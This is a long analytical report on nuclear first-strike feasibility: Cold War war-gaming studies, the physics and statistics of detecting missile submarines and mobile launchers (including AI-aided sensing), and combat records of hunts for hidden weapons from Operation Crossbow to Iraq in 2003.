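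Kennedy heard his first briefing from the subcommittee on July 20, 1961. The American Prospect later published a military aide's notes of the meeting and interpreted them as evidence of a plan for an American surprise attack in late 1963. The National Security Archive, which obtained a summary of the report, disagrees. Like the subcommittee's usual reports, this one dealt with a Soviet surprise attack and the American response, though Kennedy asked whether anyone had assessed the damage a preemptive attack would do to the Soviet Union.

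The next two reports included American first strikes. In 1962 the subcommittee still judged that the outcome would favor the United States, whoever began the war, but a year later it no longer did. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963) models a war in each year from 1964 to 1968, once with a Soviet first strike and once with an American one. In each scenario, both sides are on high alert, but the side attacked does not launch its missiles until an enemy weapon has exploded on its territory. The United States knows the location of at least 90 percent of the Soviet ICBM sites.

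If the Soviet Union had struck first in 1964, 409 of its weapons would have reached the United States and killed 93 million people. If the United States had struck first, only 108 Soviet weapons would have got through, killing 63 million. The American strike would thus have prevented about three quarters of the explosions but only a third of the deaths. One reason is that a Soviet first strike would have used some weapons on missile sites and bases, while Soviet retaliation would have been aimed almost entirely at cities. Another, which Kaysen gave, is that a few large weapons on the biggest cities cause most of the deaths.

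The subcommittee then tested a more effective first strike. For a war in 1968, it added enough American missiles to destroy 99 percent of the known unprotected Soviet missiles and 98 percent of the known hardened ones. It also assumed that only 5 percent of bombs from Soviet aircraft would reach their targets, that 23 American cities would have missile defenses, and that 34 million people would have blast shelters. Even so, 106 Soviet weapons would have landed and killed 51 million Americans. They would have come from submarines, aircraft, the few known missiles that survived, and missiles the attackers had not located well enough to target.

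The subcommittee concluded that neither country could avoid very severe damage in a full exchange, whichever struck first. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy took this to mean that the two were in a "nuclear stalemate" and that preemption no longer offered an advantage. The finding assumes that Soviet leaders, after absorbing an American strike, would keep only a reserve and aim the rest mainly at cities, even though the United States could still have destroyed their country. Kaysen had hoped to persuade them not to, but no president could have counted on that, and the death toll would be tolerable only if they held back.

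These studies also served the organizations that produced or used them. The 1963 report found a stalemate, then called for new offensive and defensive weapons beyond those already planned. General Power rejected the low estimate of Soviet missiles and at the same meeting asked for new spy flights. One of the subcommittee's staff recalled that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara grew visibly angry at a 1964 briefing on the defense of Europe and the next day proposed abolishing the subcommittee, which did not last long afterward. McNamara's official reason was that other Pentagon offices did the same work better.

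### Accuracy, sensors and the revived first strike

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press reopened the question in 2006 with *The End of MAD?*. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the expectation that each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, credits the article with questioning entrenched ideas. Lieber and Press modeled an American surprise attack on Russia's force in peacetime, with most submarines in port and most mobile launchers in their garages, and found a good chance that it would destroy every long-range weapon. Like the first case in the October 1961 draft, this attack depends on surprise and is open to a similar objection, since a Russian government that feared an attack could send submarines to sea and launchers into the field.

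In 2017 they made a broader claim, arguing in the Belfer Center brief that arsenals everywhere are becoming more vulnerable because of more accurate weapons and a revolution in remote sensing. The gain in accuracy is easier to establish. Their full article gives a single submarine warhead about an 80 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo, so two independent warheads would have a 96 percent chance. Even then, an attack would be unlikely to destroy all of several hundred silos, and accuracy doesn't help against a missile launched before the warheads arrive.

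The stronger half of the argument depends on whether better sensors can find mobile weapons on submarines and trucks. Those who accept it expect large consequences. A paper in *The New Horizon of the Nuclear Era*, from a symposium of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, argues that many old assumptions about stable deterrence need to be re-examined. Others doubt that anything so fundamental has changed. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2018) debated the 2017 article in *Correspondence* and used their title to ask whether it described a "new era or new error".

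### How many survivors are enough to deter

A strike that fails to destroy everything may still look worthwhile to a government that expects to be attacked anyway. The October 1961 draft calls an American first strike "clearly preferred", despite the millions of Americans and Europeans it might kill, because it compares this with a Soviet first strike that could kill 90 to 115 million Americans. Compared with continued peace, the same American strike would be a catastrophe. Wohlstetter described deterrence as "a matter of comparative risks". No fixed number of surviving warheads deters in every crisis.

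The number of weapons an attacker needs also depends on how well people are sheltered. Wohlstetter calculated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. Killing as many would take about 60 weapons if the city had good blast shelters, and more than a thousand if the shelters were deep in rock. Few cities have had such shelters, which is why small numbers of weapons have usually seemed frightening.

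One school of thought holds that deterrence requires assured retaliation, meaning a country's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to do unacceptable damage. China lacked that confidence for decades. In 2020 the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modeled disarming strikes on the country's forces of 1984, 2000 and 2010 and found that its ability to retaliate was far from assured. He argued that China had relied instead on first-strike uncertainty, the idea that a weak force can deter as long as the attacker cannot be sure of destroying all of it. Glaser and Fetter estimated a 5 to 45 percent chance that at least one missile in China's old silos would survive, and that missile might be aimed at Los Angeles.

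RAND had attacked this kind of reasoning in 1956. Its analysts thought that making an attack "somewhat of a gamble" was a weak deterrent, since governments do gamble when the alternatives look worse. They cited Japan's planners, who in 1941 debated whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, leaned toward the lower figure, and attacked anyway. Japan's stakes were lower than a nuclear attacker's, because in a failed raid it would have lost ships and aircraft, not its cities. A leader might accept a 40 percent chance of losing a fleet and refuse a 5 percent chance of losing Los Angeles. But predicting that refusal means guessing at one person's judgment in an emergency, which no exchange model can do.

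China now seems unwilling to depend on that guess. Kristensen and Korda's 2026 estimate is that it has 475 land-based launchers, excluding those for intermediate-range missiles. If each were as likely to be destroyed as the old silos, the chance of destroying all of them would be at most 30 percent. This assumes that every launcher holds an armed missile, but China has long kept most of its warheads in storage.

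## Engineering studies of whether submarines and mobile missiles can be found

Even with the better sensors that Lieber and Press describe, finding a submarine is a very different problem from finding a missile truck. Seawater hides a submarine even from a satellite directly overhead. A truck is protected only by roofs, trees, tunnels and the time it has had to move since it was last seen.

### Why seawater hides a submarine

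Salt makes seawater conduct electricity, and a radio wave that enters a conductor loses its energy to the currents it sets up. The wave falls to 37 percent of its strength over a distance called the skin depth, which in seawater is roughly 250 meters divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz. For a satellite's imaging radar, which operates at a billion hertz or more, the skin depth is about a centimeter or less. A submarine 100 meters down lies beneath some ten thousand skin depths, too many for any transmitter to overcome. Very low frequencies reach several meters down, so navies use them to send orders to submerged crews.

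Blue-green light travels farther through water, but not far enough to find deep submarines. Suppose that fairly clear water halves the intensity of a laser beam every 20 meters. A pulse aimed at a submarine 100 meters down travels 200 meters round trip, which leaves about a thousandth of the light. For a submarine at 200 meters, about a millionth is left. CSIS's *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection* adds that engineers have also tried to find submarines by their flaking paint, their heat and the radioactivity of their wakes, and that new technology has barely improved any of these methods.

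Sound is the exception, because at low frequencies it can cross an ocean. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. It gives the direction of the sound but not the distance, so the hunter has to maneuver or compare bearings from several places. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which gives the distance as well. But a submarine can generally hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine, according to Stefanick (2025) in *Undersea nuclear forces*. A hunter that wants to stay hidden therefore has to use passive sonar.

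Hydrophones also pick up wind, waves, animals and ships. In the deep central South China Sea, this background noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russia's northern submarines patrol, growing shipping has recently raised the noise about tenfold per decade. Off the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change of direction can weaken a sound by an extra factor of 100 to 1,000. Stefanick notes that such variations can shorten a passive sonar's range more than decades of submarine quieting have. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines how ocean warming alters the way sound travels underwater.

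Submarines can also be detected from much farther away when they move fast. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of how well American-type sonars could detect submarines in the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometers wide and connects China's coastal seas to the Pacific. Hydrophones towed behind a ship would pick up a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometers and a fast one at up to 49. A long array on the seabed would pick up the slow one at 5 to 63 kilometers and the fast one at 50 to 90. Missile submarines patrol at low speed, where they are harder to detect, and in 2009 a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic.

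### From a faint sound to a destroyed fleet

An attacker has to detect a signal, identify it as a missile submarine, track it until the order to attack arrives, and destroy the submarine before it can fire. If each of these four steps worked 95 percent of the time, independently, the attacker would have an 81 percent chance of destroying any one submarine, a 36 percent chance of destroying all of five, and a 13 percent chance of destroying all of ten.

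Detecting submarines involves a trade-off between missed submarines and false alarms. Searching a large sea requires thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a patch of noise contains a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, a detector that gives a false alarm only once in 100,000 decisions still gives ten an hour. A less sensitive detector would avoid these false alarms but would also miss the faintest submarines.

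False contacts do the most harm in tracking, which means linking contacts into a path. Enough of them produce false paths that look just like real ones. Stefanick reports that above a certain density of false contacts, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. A defender can add false contacts cheaply by playing a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised an underwater drone, Surrogat, that would imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 kilometers.

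A hunter that has found a submarine can also try to trail it, following quietly from behind. Since passive sonar gives only a target's direction, the follower must be able to move faster than its quarry without being louder. American submarines could trail Soviet ones this way for much of the Cold War. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage over Russia or China.

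### Searching for five submarines

Stefanick works through an American search for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometers of sea. The assumptions favor the searchers. Each missile submarine stays in its own area of 600,000 square kilometers, the Americans know the boundaries, and nobody interferes with the search. Ten American attack submarines, two to an area, move at 10 kilometers an hour and hear everything within 10 kilometers on either side, with no false alarms. Each pair sweeps 400 square kilometers an hour and covers its area in 63 days.

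If the missile submarines lay still, the hunters would have found all of them by then. But a moving submarine can wander into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it follows the formula for a random search:

chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−area swept / area searched)

It takes about 180 days to reach a 95 percent chance of finding each submarine, and even then the chance of having found all five is 77 percent. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10 percent.

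A disarming strike is harder, because the attacker must know where all five submarines are at the same moment. In one day, the ten hunters would have a 1.6 percent chance of finding any particular submarine and about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding all five. A longer search would help only if the hunters could track each submarine they found until the others were found.

The defender can search as well. If it scatters sensors through the area, the hunter encounters them at random, just as it encounters the missile submarine. If the defender's detection rate is three times the hunter's, the hunter is found first three times out of four. A missile submarine can also deliberately lead a follower past friendly sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called delousing. Near its own coast, the defender can use loud active sonar, aircraft and mines that the hunter cannot risk using. For these reasons,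 Stefanick expects new undersea technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them for the next 20 years and beyond.

That conclusion is firmer for American submarines than for Russian and Chinese ones. American submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean, where the same search would take at least ten times as long. Russia and China keep their submarines in protected seas near home, known as bastions, partly because American attack submarines could hear them farther out. Stefanick concedes that their safety depends on what the United States does early in a crisis. An attack submarine waiting outside a port can begin trailing a departing submarine without having to search for it. Assigning ten attack submarines to each country would take 20 of the roughly 50 in the American fleet, which would also be wanted for sinking ships and protecting carriers.

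### New sensors and new hunters

Underwater drones could in principle follow submarines more cheaply than crews can, but they soon run out of energy. A Chinese study calculated that a large American drone with an improved power system could travel 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 kilometers an hour, which would take less than two weeks. A missile submarine's patrol lasts months, so one drone would have to hand over to another wherever the submarine was. Stefanick calculates that even with a generous signaling range of 10 kilometers, this relay would take on the order of 100,000 drones across 10 million square kilometers, plus many more in transit or repair.

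Lidar, which finds objects by timing the reflections of laser pulses, has been a worry since Chinese scientists proposed a satellite, Guanlan, as a step toward a "transparent ocean". A satellite moves about 7 kilometers a second. It would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a 10-meter-wide hull three times as it passed, and each pulse would need at least a joule of energy. The laser would therefore have to emit at least about 2 kilowatts, while laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. Clouds block the beam, and they cover 50 to 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Any other object 10 meters across would produce a false contact.

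Radar can sometimes detect the surface disturbance from a submerged submarine's wake, though not the submarine itself. The effect fades quickly when the submarine is slow or deep or the wind is strong, and Stefanick finds no evidence that a satellite could use it to track missile submarines on patrol. Magnetic sensors on aircraft detect the distortion a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field, typically from about a kilometer away. Some people claim that quantum sensors could detect it from 6 kilometers. Because the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, that would take a sensor about 216 times as sensitive, and it would still cover very little of an ocean.

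In a 2025 MIT seminar, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez used order-of-magnitude calculations to assess each proposal. Quantum and advanced acoustic sensors fail because they do not address the present technical limits. Lidar and satellite sensors would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. The most promising idea was to use AI to pick submarines out of the noise in passive sonar recordings, but results in the unclassified literature suggested evolutionary rather than revolutionary progress. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), the full study, finds that AI-aided passive sonar is the only one of these technologies that can improve detection, and that a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades is highly unlikely.

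Stefanick reaches a similar view of AI for different reasons. Neural networks also do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise, and they need training data, which a navy can collect most easily in its own waters. AI may be just as useful for making convincing decoys. But the American military cleared Stefanick's text for publication in February 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

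Other researchers expect the oceans to become transparent. ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?* argued from first principles that submariners may be unable to counter detection. In 2025 City St George's, part of the University of London, published a forecast that relied on cheap drone ships and ordinary internet cables. Sound slightly strains the optical fibers in a cable, so a single cable across an ocean could in principle act as an enormous hydrophone. This would multiply the number of listening points, though the noise of the sea would still interfere at each one.

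Asia Times reports a prediction by the engineer David Stupples that such systems could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s. It also reports Chinese articles claiming that a layered detection system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defense institute, reply that this would take many interconnected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on how each target sounds. Even if the 5 percent figure were right, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten submarines at sea survived an attack, assuming each submarine's survival was independent of the others'.

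### How the US Navy followed Soviet submarines

The Soviet Union failed to keep its submarines hidden from the US Navy. Cote's *The Third Battle* (2003) describes how the Navy detected them with SOSUS, a network of long lines of hydrophones on the seabed. The original arrays had 40 hydrophones along 1,000 feet of cable. Computers on shore sorted the sound into narrow frequency bands, which made the steady hum of a submarine's machinery stand out from the noise. By 1974 there were 22 installations, on both American coasts and at chokepoints such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

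The Yankee-class missile submarines that began patrolling in the late 1960s had to pass through these chokepoints because their missiles could not reach the United States from home. The US Navy used SOSUS to detect them on the way out and sent an attack submarine after each one, sometimes following it for the entire patrol. If the attack submarine lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the target again so the attack submarine could resume following it. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, as recalling that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

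The Americans tried to keep the Soviet Navy from learning how exposed its submarines were. Aircraft and submarines following up a SOSUS contact only listened, and crews often practiced on diesel trawlers. According to *The Third Battle*, the Soviets found out from the Walker spy ring, which the US Navy broke up in 1985. Soviet exercises had shifted since the mid-1970s toward protecting missile submarines, a change that had puzzled American analysts for years.

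The American advantage in tracking Soviet submarines lasted from about 1960 to 1980. From 1973 the Soviet Union deployed Delta-class submarines whose missiles flew 3,500 to nearly 5,000 miles, so they could stay behind the American barriers. Quieter attack submarines followed, the Victor III in the late 1970s and then the Akula. One participant recalled that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to find and follow a single submarine. The methods for quieting submarines were already public. Robert Morse, the Navy's research chief, had told Congress in 1965 that American submarines were quiet because engineers had worked through every pump, mounting and pipe. The Americans also tested their own submarines against SOSUS, which revealed faults they would otherwise have missed.

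Even at its best, this tracking had gaps. In October 1962 five Soviet submarines sailed from the Arctic to the Caribbean, and nobody detected them until they met the American ships enforcing the quarantine of Cuba. At any time in the 1980s, 80 to 90 percent of about 65 Soviet missile submarines were in port, where they were easy targets for a surprise nuclear attack. But during a long conventional war they could have put to sea together, and most unclassified studies doubted that the Americans could then have found so many. Soviet admirals evidently took the danger seriously, since they held back some of their best attack submarines to guard the missile submarines.

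Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, extend the argument to mobile missiles and to the years after the Cold War. They contend that American intelligence on such targets was far better than most experts believed, and that forces meant to strike second were therefore more vulnerable. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises the research but expects critics to object that the argument so often rests on words like "likely" and "could have". The wording is cautious partly because the records that would settle the matter are still classified.

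The same secrecy limits every open study of present-day forces. An analyst using published sources in 1970 could not have known how many Soviet submarines had American submarines following them. Sanchez relies on unclassified literature to judge AI, and Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, had to submit the paper to a Pentagon review before publishing. Horowitz (2026), testifying to a congressional commission about China's Transparent Oceans program, called the conclusions "necessarily tentative" because so little information is public. A secret breakthrough is possible, though a secret ocean-wide sensor network is harder to imagine than a secret algorithm.

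### Finding trucks from above

Radar satellites can photograph trucks at night and through clouds, but a satellite in low orbit circles the earth in about an hour and a half and is out of sight of any given road within minutes. If each satellite gets four usable looks at a road every day, the average gap between looks is six hours with one satellite, 15 minutes with 24, and one minute with 360. A truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour can pass several junctions in 15 minutes and end up among hundreds of others. In one minute it covers only a kilometer, so an analyst has a much better chance of recognizing it as the same truck.

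Unlike the opacity of seawater, the gap between looks is a problem that money can solve. Stefanick notes that existing satellites of several kinds can together revisit most of the ocean every few hours, and expects more of them. Hills and buildings can still block satellite radar, because it views the ground at a slant. A radar that detects movement loses a truck when it stops, while one that makes sharp still images blurs or misplaces a moving truck, so continuous tracking requires both. The defender can also jam the radar or feed false targets into its images, though Stefanick cautions that convincing deception requires knowing the satellite's position very exactly.

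There are too many pictures for human analysts to examine, so the search needs AI image recognition. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million other large trucks, and a program recognizes 99 percent of the launchers and mistakes one in a thousand of the other trucks for a launcher. It will flag 99 launchers and 1,000 other trucks. If the errors in a second look were independent of those in the first, it would leave 98 launchers and about one other truck. But a truck that resembles a launcher today will probably resemble one tomorrow, and a good decoy will fool the program every time. More pictures of the same type do not fix this common-cause failure on the attacker's side, but a different kind of evidence, such as a radio signal or the heat of an engine, might.

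If the defender adds 400 good decoys to its 100 launchers, the attacker must destroy 500 targets or learn to tell them apart. The defender has to keep moving the decoys and guarding them like real launchers, or the attacker can identify them by their behavior. The program in the example also missed one real launcher, and a disarming strike must not miss any.

Tunnels hide launchers completely, but a launcher normally has to come out to fire, and a satellite can watch the entrances. Satellites can also watch garrison gates. A truck leaving its garrison, like a submarine leaving port, starts from a known place, so the attacker does not have to search for it. Peacetime habits therefore matter a great deal. If launchers spend most of their time in their garages, an attacker needs only the garages' locations, and if they always drive to the same few clearings, it can learn the routes. A government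 that has warning can change these habits within hours.

Long and Green trace a long American effort to overcome these defenses with intercepted radio signals, satellites and drones. Drones can stay over a road for a day at a time and watch it between satellite passes, but they have to survive the enemy's air defenses. A watcher who already knows a regiment's garrisons, radio habits and usual hiding places has far less ground to search than one who has only a map. Crews hunting launchers in wartime have often lacked that preparation.

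### If research ran ten times faster

The forecasts for submarines assume that sensors will improve at roughly their usual pace. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would follow if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 there would have been a century's worth of advances. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, and before the last of them first deployed, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life. They offer this as an illustration and avoid predicting dates. If it came true, the 20 years of progress that Stefanick's forecast covers from 2025 would be complete by the middle of 2031.

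Faster research would not affect all of the obstacles equally.

| Method | Main obstacle | What faster research could change |
|---|---|---|
| Radar through the water | Seawater absorbs it within about a centimeter | Nothing |
| Lidar from satellites | Water and clouds absorb or scatter the light | Cheaper, stronger lasers, but not the clouds |
| Magnetic sensors | The signal weakens with the cube of distance | Sensitivity, which adds little range |
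| Radar images of wakes | Slow, deep submarines barely disturb the surface | Better separation of wakes from waves, if a trace exists |
| Passive sonar | Background noise and quiet targets | Better processing, until too little signal is left |
| Underwater drones | Energy, engine noise and communication | Potentially all three |
| Satellites tracking trucks | Gaps between looks, decoys and tunnels | Cheaper satellites and better recognition |

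The prediction that no radar will ever see through the sea is as safe as any in this field. It is much less certain that drones will remain too weak and too few, because that depends on batteries, quiet engines and factories. Predictions about passive sonar fall in between. Nobody can recover a signal completely buried in noise, but open sources do not show how close the best systems already are to that limit.

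The outcome also depends on which side's research is faster. Stefanick expects sensors to improve in parallel on both sides, which would let the defender use each advance first, close to home. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale assumes instead that one side has a large lead in AI and can answer each countermeasure faster than the other side can invent the next. With that lead, pimpale estimates, it could break out in two to five years. The two disagree mainly about the size of the lead. However, some of the defender's best countermeasures need little invention, because it can already slow its submarines down, send more of them to sea and play recordings of submarines.

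Even if the equipment could be designed instantly, building it would take time. Suppose that faster research made passive sonar ten times as sensitive. If sound spread evenly in all directions, the sonar's range would roughly triple, and the chance of finding all five submarines in one day in Stefanick's example would rise from one in a billion to about one in three million. Raising the chance to 90 percent would take about 240 times the original search effort. At the original sonar range, this would require some 2,400 hunters as capable as an American attack submarine, operating undetected in waters that the enemy patrols.

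## The combat record of hunts for hidden forces, 1944 to 2003

Engineering studies estimate what a sensor could detect under stated conditions, but combat adds bad weather, tired crews and an enemy who changes methods. In four wars between 1944 and 2003, air forces that controlled the sky tried to find and destroy weapons that the other side was hiding or moving. They could succeed by destroying a launcher, which removes it for good, or by suppressing it, so that its crew fires less often or not at all while the hunt continues.

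### Operation Crossbow

Operation Crossbow was the British and American campaign against the German V-1, a small pilotless jet that took off from a ramp, and the V-2, a ballistic missile. In 1943 Allied photographs revealed launching sites in northwestern France, which analysts called ski sites after the shape of one of the buildings. The Allies cataloged 96 and bombed them heavily. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a blog post by secretaryrofdefenserock, cites the American bombing survey as reporting that the Germans never used more than two of them.

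The Germans then switched to simpler "modified sites", with good camouflage and prefabricated buildings that needed little construction. The Allies had found more than 60 of these before the first V-1 flew toward England in June 1944, but bombing them had little effect on the rate of fire. That summer the Germans launched just over 80 V-1s a day. The Allies often knew where to bomb, but the sites were small, and the Germans could give one up without losing much.

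Crossbow took about 69,000 sorties (flights by single aircraft) and 137,000 tons of bombs. The official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II* credits 1,500 medium-bomber sorties in the weeks after the Normandy landings with seriously damaging six to nine sites, or roughly one site for every 170 to 250 sorties. The heavy bombers did worse.

V-2 crews needed even less space, and launches ended only when Allied troops overran the firing areas. But attacks on the early sites delayed the V-weapon offensive by an estimated three to six months, according to Kipphut's *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts*, a US Air Force study that secretaryrofdefenserock draws on. As a result, the offensive began only after the Normandy landings.

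### The 1991 hunt for Iraqi Scuds

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. American commanders had considered these missiles militarily unimportant and had no plan for hunting mobile launchers. They improvised one after the first missiles hit Israel, because Israeli retaliation could have split the coalition.

Coalition aircraft struck the fixed launch sites in western Iraq on the first night, but Iraq never fired from them. Most of the mobile launchers had probably left their bases by the end of August 1990, more than four months earlier. Planners had hoped to see hours of preparation before each launch, as in Soviet exercises, but Iraqi crews cut the preparation time, received orders by landline or courier, fired mostly at night and drove off within minutes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round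 Three*, the Pentagon calculated that a launcher could be five miles away after ten minutes, leaving 78 square miles to search.

Launchers were also hard to recognize with the aircraft's sensors. In a test before the war, crews given a real launcher's precise coordinates had less than a 50 percent chance of finding it, and finding it was "virtually impossible" when the missile was lying flat. During the war, pilots saw 42 launches but could keep track of the site well enough to attack in only eight cases. UN inspectors later could not tell the best Iraqi decoys from real launchers at more than 25 yards, even on the ground.

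The coalition made about 1,460 strikes on Iraq's missile forces. Nearly half hit fixed sites or possible hiding places such as culverts and overpasses, and crews reported only about 215 as attacks on mobile launchers. In about a thousand more patrols, the aircraft ended up bombing other targets.

Aircrews claimed to have destroyed around 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed at least nine more. Iraq probably had between 19 launchers, the number it declared after the war, and about 36, an American estimate. UN teams destroyed ten of the declared launchers and confirmed that Iraq had destroyed the other nine. secretaryrofdefenserock cites the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official American review, for the finding that military intelligence could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any launchers. Crews had mostly hit decoys, fuel trucks and other vehicles. The true number was far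 below 80, though not necessarily zero, since Iraq's declaration may have been incomplete and a few wrecks could have escaped notice.

The hunt did better at suppressing launches. Iraq fired 33 of its 88 missiles in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and then averaged 1.5 a day. UN teams later verified the destruction of about 140 more, so Iraq had not run out. It may have been saving missiles, but the patrols and the attacks on roads probably account for part of the drop. Launches increased again in the fifth week, and on February 25 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran.

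Iraq's nuclear program survived the bombing in the 1991 Gulf War because American planners did not know about more than half of its sites. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq developed three separate methods of enriching uranium and hid and dispersed the plants. The planners began the war with two nuclear sites on their target list and ended it with eight, of which analysts judged five destroyed and two damaged. UN inspectors later counted 21. Aircraft had bombed some of the unlisted sites without planners knowing their nuclear role, and Iraqi workers moved fuel and machinery into nearby fields during the war.

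### Kosovo in 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its attacks on the Albanian population of Kosovo. Serbian troops hid their vehicles under trees and in villages, and set out decoys. Fisk (1999), in *Liberation Of Kosovo*, describes fake guns and painted roads. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, reports that clouds covered at least half the sky 72 percent of the time. Pilots usually stayed above the reach of small missiles and guns, and had to positively identify each target before attacking.

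The estimates of Serbian losses fell sharply as investigators looked harder.

| Estimate | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armored personnel carriers | Other artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon claim, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Wrecks found in Kosovo | 26 | 12 to 18 | 20 |
| Fall in Yugoslavia's declared holdings, 1999 to 2000 | 10 | 20 | 14 |

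(The NATO figures count successful strikes, which include damage. For personnel carriers, the British government's statement in Hansard (2000) gives 12 wrecks, and survey data published by Newsweek give 18.)

NATO's assessors visited 429 locations. The Independent reported that, for 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, they found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 strikes on other evidence, such as cockpit video. They attributed 19 claims to duplicate reports and nine to decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60.

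The dispute is mainly about the 67. General John Corley, who led the assessment, argued that armies clear damaged equipment from the battlefield. *Disjointed War* finds this unlikely to explain many of the missing wrecks. Inspectors saw no drag marks, and the Serbs would have had to move the wrecks under air attack with few heavy transporters. Yugoslavia's declared holdings also fell only slightly, although it could have lied about them or replaced its losses, and repaired vehicles would not appear as losses. Even so, the physical evidence is much closer to the low figures than to the Pentagon's.

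General Wesley Clark, the NATO commander, said that the bombing had kept the Serbian forces "in hiding, under wraps, ineffective". His claim of suppression is only partly convincing. Hidden tanks could not maneuver freely, but the number of Yugoslav ground troops in Kosovo more than tripled during the campaign, and the troops kept driving out civilians, which did not require tanks in the open.

NATO had more success in suppressing Serbian air defenses. Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, reports that NATO aircraft fired at least 743 missiles that home in on radars. By the last week, NATO had confirmed destroying only three of about 25 mobile SA-6 missile batteries. Official figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine put losses among the older SA-2 and SA-3 units at about 70 percent. The Serbian crews stayed dispersed and switched on their radars for perhaps 20 seconds at a time, a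 method that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Balkan Air War* traces to Iraq's experience in 1991.

These precautions made the crews hard to kill but their fire less accurate. They launched more than 800 missiles and shot down two piloted aircraft. The surviving batteries still forced NATO to fly more escorts and keep its surveillance aircraft farther away. Air Force Materiel Command notes that the Serbs fired as many missiles on the last day as on the first.

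### Iraq in 2003

The United States prepared for the 2003 invasion of Iraq with the Scud hunt in mind. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File*, pilots and special forces trained in Nevada to find and destroy missiles. The US Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) shows that commanders assigned about a tenth of their combat air effort to suppressing missiles and other means of delivering weapons of mass destruction. Aircraft struck 832 aim points for this purpose. Iraq launched 19 surface-to-surface missiles in 30 days, compared with 88 in 43 days in 1991.

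The lower number may be a poor measure of the hunters' skill, because there was much less to hunt. Western intelligence suspected that Iraq had up to 20 of the longer-range missiles it had used in 1991 and about a dozen launchers, but the Congressional Research Service wrote in 2003 that coalition forces had been unable to verify this. UN inspectors had already accounted for 817 of the 819 Scuds Iraq bought from the Soviet Union, according to the Wisconsin Project, which tracks weapons programs. Some crews over the western desert may have been looking for launchers that did not exist.

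Iraq did have shorter-range missiles, and American ground troops found some of them. AFP's *US troops seize 15 Iraqi air force planes, banned Al-Samoud missile* (2003) reports that local people led soldiers to a missile and five mobile rocket launchers in Baghdad. As in 1944 and 1945, an army was occupying the territory from which the enemy fired. Surveillance was better than in 1991, but the invasion and the shortage of targets also affected the results, so it is unclear how much the better surveillance helped. Fabian Hoffmann, writing for CEPA, a Washington research institute, calls the results of the 1991 and 2003 hunts in Iraq limited and says Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran was arguably the first large-scale success.

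### From conventional hunts to a disarming strike

None of these campaigns provides a value of p for a nuclear first strike. The hunters used conventional weapons and the sensors of their time, and they could try again the next day. These differences would help a nuclear attacker in some ways and the defender in others.

The size of a nuclear explosion helps the attacker. A pilot in 1991 had to find the launcher itself, while a nuclear attacker could bombard the area around its last known position. With the lethal radii that Evans and Schwalbe use for mobile launchers, covering the 78-square-mile area given by the Pentagon would take roughly 25 to 120 warheads, before allowing for overlap. That is a lot of warheads to use on one truck, but it is possible. But the pilots knew where to look only because they had seen a missile take off. A disarming strike has to find the launchers before they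 fire, which aircrews in 1991 almost never managed.

The defender benefits when the attacker has only one chance. The coalition hunted Scuds for six weeks and NATO hunted tanks for eleven, and neither came close to destroying all its targets. Suppressing launches is also much less useful against nuclear weapons. Reducing Scud launches from 4.7 a day to 1.5 helped when each missile carried less than 180 kilograms of explosive. With nuclear warheads, one day at the lower rate could have destroyed one or two cities. Suppression would help a nuclear attacker only if it stopped every launch until further strikes had destroyed the launchers.

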